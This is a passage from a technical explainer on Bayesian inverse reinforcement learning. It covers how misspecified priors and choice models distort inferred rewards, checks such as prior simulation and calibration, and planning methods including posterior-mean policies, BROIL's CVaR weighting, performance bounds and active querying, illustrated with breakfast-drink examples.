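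*Human irrationality* (2021) adds that a bias can sometimes help an observer who models it correctly. Suppose there are two rewards near a dangerous hole. A rational person walks away whatever the rewards are worth, so the observer learns nothing about them. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, revealing which it is. However, wrongly modeling a biased person as a Boltzmann chooser harms inference far more than the bias does under a correct model.

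Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that very mild misspecification of the model can produce very large errors in the inferred reward function. Schwarzer and colleagues cite a related 2023 result by Hong and colleagues for tasks where actions vary continuously, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. In these tasks, arbitrarily small errors in the choice model can cause almost arbitrarily large errors in the inferred rewards.

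These are mostly worst cases, but the breakfast example shows how easily such errors can arise. Suppose a person's d is 8, and on 2% of mornings they are distracted and pick a drink at random. They take tea on 99.0% of mornings, whereas the Boltzmann model with beta at 1 predicts 99.97%. An observer who doesn't allow for distraction will infer a d of 4.6 from a long record, and will become more confident in that value as the record grows.

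If the designer adds the rate of distraction as another unknown, the observer is no longer falsely confident but loses much of its precision about d. Every d from 4.6 upwards now fits the record when paired with a rate of distraction between zero and about 2%, and the priors on d and on distraction determine which combinations the observer favours. Observing a different kind of choice could narrow the range. If making tea required extra effort worth 5, an undistracted person with a d of 4.6 would choose it on about 40% of mornings, and the distracted person with a d of 8 on about 94%.

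## Testing the prior and acting on the remaining uncertainty

The observer who ignored the tea drinker's distracted mornings grew more and more confident in the wrong value of d, and nothing in the posterior indicated the error. Six checks, the first of which needs no demonstrations, can expose such errors before a system acts on what it has inferred.

### Simulating people from the prior

The designer tests the prior by drawing reward functions from it, planning with each one, and looking at the resulting behaviour. The prior fails the test if the simulated people behave in ways the designer finds implausible.

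If every reward has an independent normal prior with variance 1, and beta is 1, only 4% of simulated people choosing between two drinks at breakfast take the one they like less on fewer than one morning in 20. The same prior produces far fewer mistakes when people choose between two rooms, where they stay for good and collect the room's reward at every later step. With gamma at 0.95, the gap between the Q-values is 19 times the gap between the rewards, and 91% of simulated people pick the worse room less than one time in 20. A designer who finds the drink choices believable may well reject the room choices as too close to perfect.

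Even the priors that Lazzati and Metelli built to favour no policy in one environment may favour some policies in another, so a prior needs to be checked in every environment where the system will operate.

The simulation should also include choices that the demonstrations will never contain. These normal priors imply that half of all people would rather have nothing than coffee. That is hard to believe of café customers, and a record of tea and coffee orders can't correct it.

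### What the demonstrations changed

After the inference, the designer compares the prior and posterior for each conclusion the system will use. The table shows this comparison for the record of 48 teas out of 50, with the same normal priors on the two drinks.

| Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the difference between the rewards | 2 | 0.3 |
| Variance of their sum | 2 | 2 |
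| Probability that the person prefers tea to coffee | 50% | over 99.9% |
| Probability that the person prefers nothing to coffee | 50% | 96% |

The belief in the second row comes entirely from the prior, as does any conclusion that hasn't moved. A conclusion that has moved may also depend on the prior, which is easier to miss. In the last row, the probability moved a long way, but only because the prior treats the two drinks as independent.

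Bou and colleagues track how far the posterior shrinks when they infer a language model's objectives, and also test those objectives by fine-tuning a model with them. The fine-tuning test is useful because a posterior can shrink around a wrong value. The posterior over the list −1, 0 and 1, for example, put nearly all its probability on a d of 1 when the record pointed to about 3.

### A second prior

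Repeating the inference under a different prior shows which conclusions depend on the original prior, because those conclusions change.

| Independent priors on tea and coffee | Prefers tea to coffee | Prefers nothing to coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean 0, variance 1 | 100% | 98% |
| Laplace, centred on 0, b = 1 | 100% | 88% |
| Normal, mean 2, variance 1 | 100% | 24% |

The third prior, which is reasonable for people who have chosen to visit a café, reverses the second conclusion. A designer who tried only the first two rows would miss this and might call both conclusions robust. Changing the shape of the curve was a weak test because the first two priors contain the same assumption about how much the person likes drinks in general, which can't be inferred from the breakfasts. The second prior should differ from the first on whatever can't be inferred from the demonstrations.

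### Counting how often intervals contain the truth

A program can also compute the posterior wrongly. To test for this, the designer draws a reward function from the prior, simulates demonstrations from it, runs the inference, and repeats this many times. The posterior's 90% intervals should contain the true values 90% of the time.

*Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018) describes a more detailed version. If the program returns 99 independent posterior samples, the true value should be equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks among them. Too many ranks at both ends mean the posterior is too narrow, and too many in the middle mean it is too wide. Too many at only one end mean the estimates are biased.

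Ramachandran and Amir ran an early check of this kind on a problem with 16 states. They compared their posterior samples with the simulated reward functions that had produced the same recorded path, and the two sets looked alike. Bajgar and colleagues also used rewards drawn from the prior when they found 90% coverage for QVIRL.

Passing this test is no evidence that the prior fits real people. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) points out that the intervals have the right coverage on average over the prior, not for every true value. Suppose half of a café's customers have a d of 4 and half have a d of −4, and the observer uses a normal prior with variance 2 and watches each customer for five mornings. Even if a customer chooses tea every morning, the observer ends up with less than a 2% probability that d is above 4, so a 90% interval that cuts off 5% at each end misses the true value for every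 customer. The simulation test would still pass, because fewer than one in 200 of its simulated customers have preferences that strong.

### When no candidate fits

For a sampled prior, the designer can compare the best candidate with a model that has no reward function. On the longer tea record, the best candidate is d = 1, which predicts tea on 73% of mornings. A model with one free probability matches the observed 96% and makes the record about 10,600 times as probable. A ratio this large is a clear sign that the true value is missing from the list, so the designer should reserve some probability for other values. For five teas out of five, the ratio is only 4.8, which could easily be chance.

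In a larger task, the unrestricted model could be a network that predicts actions directly from the situation. The designer should compare the two models on new records, because a flexible model can fit its training data well by memorising noise.

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) describes a woman who pushes a robot arm because she wants it to stay farther from her, when none of the robot's candidate objectives involves distance from people. If the robot updates its beliefs as usual, it will change some other objective that she never meant to correct. The paper proposes that the robot estimate how relevant each push is to its candidate objectives, and learn less from pushes that none of them explains well.

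*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) extends this idea to demonstrations and reports that the method helped a robot arm detect when it could not explain a person's input. The method and the tea test share two limits. A wrong set of candidates can still explain the behaviour fairly well, so the misfit looks like ordinary noise. A large misfit also doesn't show which part of the model is wrong. For example, a person with a d of 1 and a beta of 3 would take tea on 95% of mornings. The list would then be fine, and the choice model would need correcting.

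### A changed environment

Reward functions that fit the demonstrations equally well can still favor different actions in a new environment. To test for this, the designer draws several reward functions from the posterior and plans with each in a changed environment. If the plans conflict, the demonstrations haven't settled what the person would want there. Matching plans mean it may be safe for the system to act, but only if the prior covers the real possibilities. When tea is sold out, for example, 98% of the draws under the first normal prior lead to plans that refuse coffee, and that agreement came from the prior.

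A stronger test compares the plans with known rewards. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues did this with simulated experts in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They generated sets of ten environments that shared a reward function but had different transition probabilities. In some sets the environments differed about equally, and in others some were much more alike than the rest. After 100 demonstrations, they measured the largest loss across 1,000 new environments.

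| Method | Demonstrations from | Largest loss, evenly different | Largest loss, unevenly different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the expert's actions | One environment | 0.151 | 0.200 |
| IRL | One environment | 0.182 | 0.244 |
| IRL, taking environments in turn | Up to ten | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| IRL, choosing the most informative | Up to ten | 0.029 | 0.126 |

Rewards learned in one environment transferred worse than plain copying, although transfer is the usual argument for learning rewards.

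Villin and colleagues also proved a two-term bound that explains the failure. The first term shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The second comes from parts of the reward function that matter in the new environment but affect behaviour in none of the old ones, so more demonstrations in the old environments don't reduce it. This term grows with the square of the largest reward weights the designer allows, and only that assumption limits this part of the reward.

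The system's own knowledge can also change. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) uses a puzzle in which one door hides gold worth 10 and the other a tiger worth −100. The expert knows where the gold is and opens that door. The system doesn't know, but it can listen for the tiger first, which reduces its reward by 1. If listening always reveals where the tiger is and rewards aren't discounted, listening first yields a reward of 9, while opening a door at random yields −45 on average.

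The expert never listens, so the demonstrations contain almost no evidence about the penalty for listening. Vuorio and colleagues therefore have the designer supply a separate prior on that penalty. If the prior's mean were above 55, the system would open a door at random, and the demonstrations could not correct the prior.

### Planning with the average reward

Once the checks are done, the system still has to choose one policy for many possible reward functions. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the policy with the highest expected return is the optimal policy for the mean reward function. For a fixed policy pi, the values of all the states are

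V_pi(R) = (I − gamma × P_pi)^(−1) R,

where P_pi is the table of transition probabilities under pi. The matrix doesn't depend on R, so averaging over the posterior gives

average of V_pi(R) = (I − gamma × P_pi)^(−1) × (average of R) = V_pi(average of R).

The optimal policy for the average reward maximises the right-hand side, so it also maximises the left-hand side. It minimises the expected loss too, because the loss is V*(R) − V_pi(R), where V*(R) is the best possible value under R and does not depend on pi.

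The result holds under four conditions:

- the system knows the transition probabilities;
- it will learn nothing more about the rewards while it acts;
- the designer cares only about the average outcome;
- the mean reward is finite.

The last condition can fail, for example when d has a Cauchy prior and the person chooses tea all five times. The posterior mean of d is then infinite, because the likelihood stays close to 1 as d grows and the prior's tail falls off too slowly.

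Ramachandran and Amir also state the theorem for other ways of combining the losses from different starting states, such as the square root of the sum of their squares, but their proof covers only sums and averages. With squared losses, a policy that concentrates its losses on one reward function can sometimes do better than the policy for the mean reward function.

The mean depends on the size of each possible value of d as well as its probability. If there is a 70% probability that d is 1 and a 30% probability that d is −4, the mean is −0.5 and the system serves coffee, although the person probably prefers tea. This is the right choice if those values are right. But the −4 may be that large because of the prior, and if the designer had limited rewards to a narrower range, the system would have served tea.

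### When the mean contradicts the demonstrator

Choi and Kim used a five-state chain to argue against using the posterior mean. The person in the example always tries to move right, but the policy that is optimal for the mean reward takes the other action in the leftmost state. Under a uniform prior, it also does so in the second state.

With a discount factor of 0.9, and if a move off either end leaves the person in place, trying to move right from the left end is best only when the left reward is less than about 0.26 times the right one. Choi and Kim's normal priors peak at the true rewards, 0.1 on the left and 1 on the right, but they also restrict both rewards to between 0 and 1. This restriction moves the prior means to 0.47 on the left and 0.54 on the right, a ratio of 0.87. The demonstrations pull the ratio of the posterior means towards the true ratio, but not far enough to bring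 it below the threshold.

This does not contradict the theorem. Under the Boltzmann model, the recorded move from the left end could have been a mistake, so staying there earns more on average over everyone who might have produced this record. Choi and Kim judge the policy by the rewards of the actual person in the example, for whom staying earns less.

A designer who is sure the demonstrator doesn't make mistakes should express that belief by raising beta in the choice model. As beta grows, the posterior concentrates on reward functions that make the recorded actions optimal. Their average makes those actions optimal too, so the disagreement disappears.

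Choi and Kim prefer the MAP estimate, and it also did better in their gridworlds. With the correct normal prior, planning with the MAP estimate lost less value than planning with the sampled mean in all four settings where they ran both. With 36 weights, the loss was 0.16 for the MAP estimate and 2.21 for the mean. If the prior, the choice model and the computation were all exact, no method could beat the mean on average, so at least one of them was probably inexact. The expert followed an optimal policy instead of a Boltzmann one, and the sampler may not have run long enough.

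Ramachandran and Amir counter that the posterior in IRL often has several separate peaks, and that the highest one may contain only a small share of the probability.

### Avoiding rare but serious losses

A policy that is best on average may accept a small chance of disaster. Suppose stew is worth 4 to a guest who can eat it and −20 to a guest who is allergic, and there is a 5% probability that this guest is allergic. The stew is worth 2.8 on average and soup is worth 2 for certain, so a policy that maximizes average value chooses the stew.

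Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, let the designer give extra weight to bad outcomes. Their method, BROIL, maximises

lambda × average return + (1 − lambda) × CVaR.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst cases, such as the worst 5% of the posterior. CVaR is −20 for the stew and 2 for the soup, so the system serves stew only if lambda is above 0.965. BROIL finds the best policy with a linear programme, which a laptop solved in a few hundred seconds for problems with thousands of states.

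One test used only a prior over the costs of running a factory machine, with no demonstrations. Neglecting the machine was cheap on average but occasionally very expensive, especially late in its life. The policy optimized for mean reward never replaced parts, while the policy optimized for only the worst 1% of cases always replaced them in the last of four stages and sometimes in the second and third.

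In another test, a single demonstration suggested that red squares were worse than white ones, but not by how much. From starting points that the demonstration didn't cover, the policy that was optimal for the mean reward took a shortcut through the red squares. Maximising CVaR alone still led through one red square, because in some of the worst cases white squares were almost as bad as red ones, so a short route mattered most. When Brown and colleagues measured each return relative to the demonstrator's, the most cautious policy avoided red squares. A cautious designer therefore has to choose a baseline for the system's results.

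CVaR covers only the risks that the posterior includes. If the designer's prior consists of past guests, none of whom had an allergy, the stew's CVaR is 4 and serving it looks safe.

### Bounds on the loss

A designer may also want to know how bad a chosen policy could be. In *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum sample reward functions from the posterior and calculate the policy's loss under each. With 1,000 independent samples sorted from smallest to largest loss, the 950th loss estimates the level that the true loss has a 95% probability of staying below. They use the 961st to be 95% sure that sampling error hasn't made the estimate too low. They also fix the sum of the absolute reward weights at 1, because otherwise doubling every reward would double the loss.

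On 200 random grids, this bound was above the true loss about 98% of the time. It exceeded the true loss by 0.94 on average after one demonstration and by 0.13 after nine. An earlier theoretical bound exceeded it by an average of 143 and 48, and would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to get as close as the new bound did with one.

In a driving simulation, the method ranked three policies after a single demonstration of safe driving:

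| Policy | Average collisions | Loss bound | Bound from feature counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
| Stays on the road, ignores cars | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
| Stays on the road, aims at cars | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

The last column shows how each policy scores against the demonstrator under the least favourable weights, based on how often they used each lane and hit other cars. The only safe policy scores worst because the demonstrator had used all the lanes.

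These bounds depend on the choice model. When the demonstrator acted at random 20% of the time, an observer who set beta at 50 often got bounds below the true loss. The bounds stayed accurate when beta was above 1 and no higher than 10.

The calculated losses depend on the prior just as much, and the grid test could not show this because the true weights came from the assumed uniform distribution. Suppose making tea now requires extra effort worth 2 for the observer whose list of candidates stops at a d of 1. The system makes coffee, which is the best choice under every candidate on the list, so the calculated loss is zero at every confidence level. For a person whose d is 3, the true loss is 1 every morning.

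### Choosing the next demonstration

If the loss bound is too high, the system can ask for more demonstrations. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) uses the bound to choose which states to ask about. Its method, ActiveVaR, plans with the MAP estimate and calculates a loss bound for each possible starting state. It asks the person what to do in the state with the highest bound, updates the posterior, and stops when every bound is below a chosen threshold.

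ActiveVaR reduced losses faster than asking for demonstrations where the person's action was most uncertain. In one test where only a few questions were informative, choosing states at random took 3.45 times as many demonstrations as ActiveVaR to bring the worst loss below 0.01. A robot setting a table used the same idea, rearranging the objects and asking where the vase should go. When the person instead criticised the robot's own attempts, an older method learned more from each answer, but it took 866 seconds to choose a question, compared with 0.01 seconds for ActiveVaR.

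Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a high loss from one starting state may come from a decision much later on the path, where a question would be more useful. They also found that a rule that selects questions about the least predictable actions failed worse. Their grid included a jail cell where every action had the same result, so a person would act at random there even if their values were known. The rule selected the jail every time, and the answers provided no useful information.

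The PAC-EIG method considers every alternative to the planned action in every state. It classifies each alternative as no better, slightly better or much better than the planned action, then requests the demonstration expected to be most informative about these classifications. The aim is a policy whose loss is below epsilon with posterior probability at least 1 − delta.

Bajgar and colleagues proved a limit on the expected number of requests, but it is very loose. With 100 states, four actions, beta at 4, gamma at 0.9, and epsilon and delta both at 0.1, the limit is about 1.5 trillion. On a grid with 100 states and two starting points, a version of the method that focuses on states the policy often visits met the same standard within 50 requests and clearly outperformed ActiveVaR. On a smaller grid where the person could start anywhere, PAC-EIG and ActiveVaR did about equally well.

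A system that will act only in the current environment can stop querying about two actions once it has learned which is better. If it will act elsewhere, it may also need to learn how much better. Villin and colleagues therefore have the expert give each new demonstration in the environment expected to add the most information about the reward. With 100 mazes to choose from, their method reached the same loss after 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did after 100. It often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The expert moved at random in these, which showed that no ordinary square was worth more than another.

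These methods all use the current posterior to choose what to ask, so a wrong prior can keep them from asking the most useful question. An observer who is almost certain that d is 1 expects to learn nothing from watching the person on mornings when tea takes extra effort. Yet those mornings would reveal the error, since a person with a d of 3 would still make tea on most of them. A designer can guard against this by choosing a few requests without using the posterior. Ten mornings when tea takes extra effort might be enough, because a person with a d of 1 would have only about a 1 in 200 chance of making tea on seven or more of them.
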